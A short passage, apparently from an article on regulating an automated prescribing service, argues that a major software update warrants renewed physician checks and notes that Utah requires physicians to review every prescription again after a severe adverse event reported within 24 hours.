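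Early reviews are evidence only about the version physicians reviewed, so a major update would be a good reason to return to closer checks. Utah already requires this after a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.
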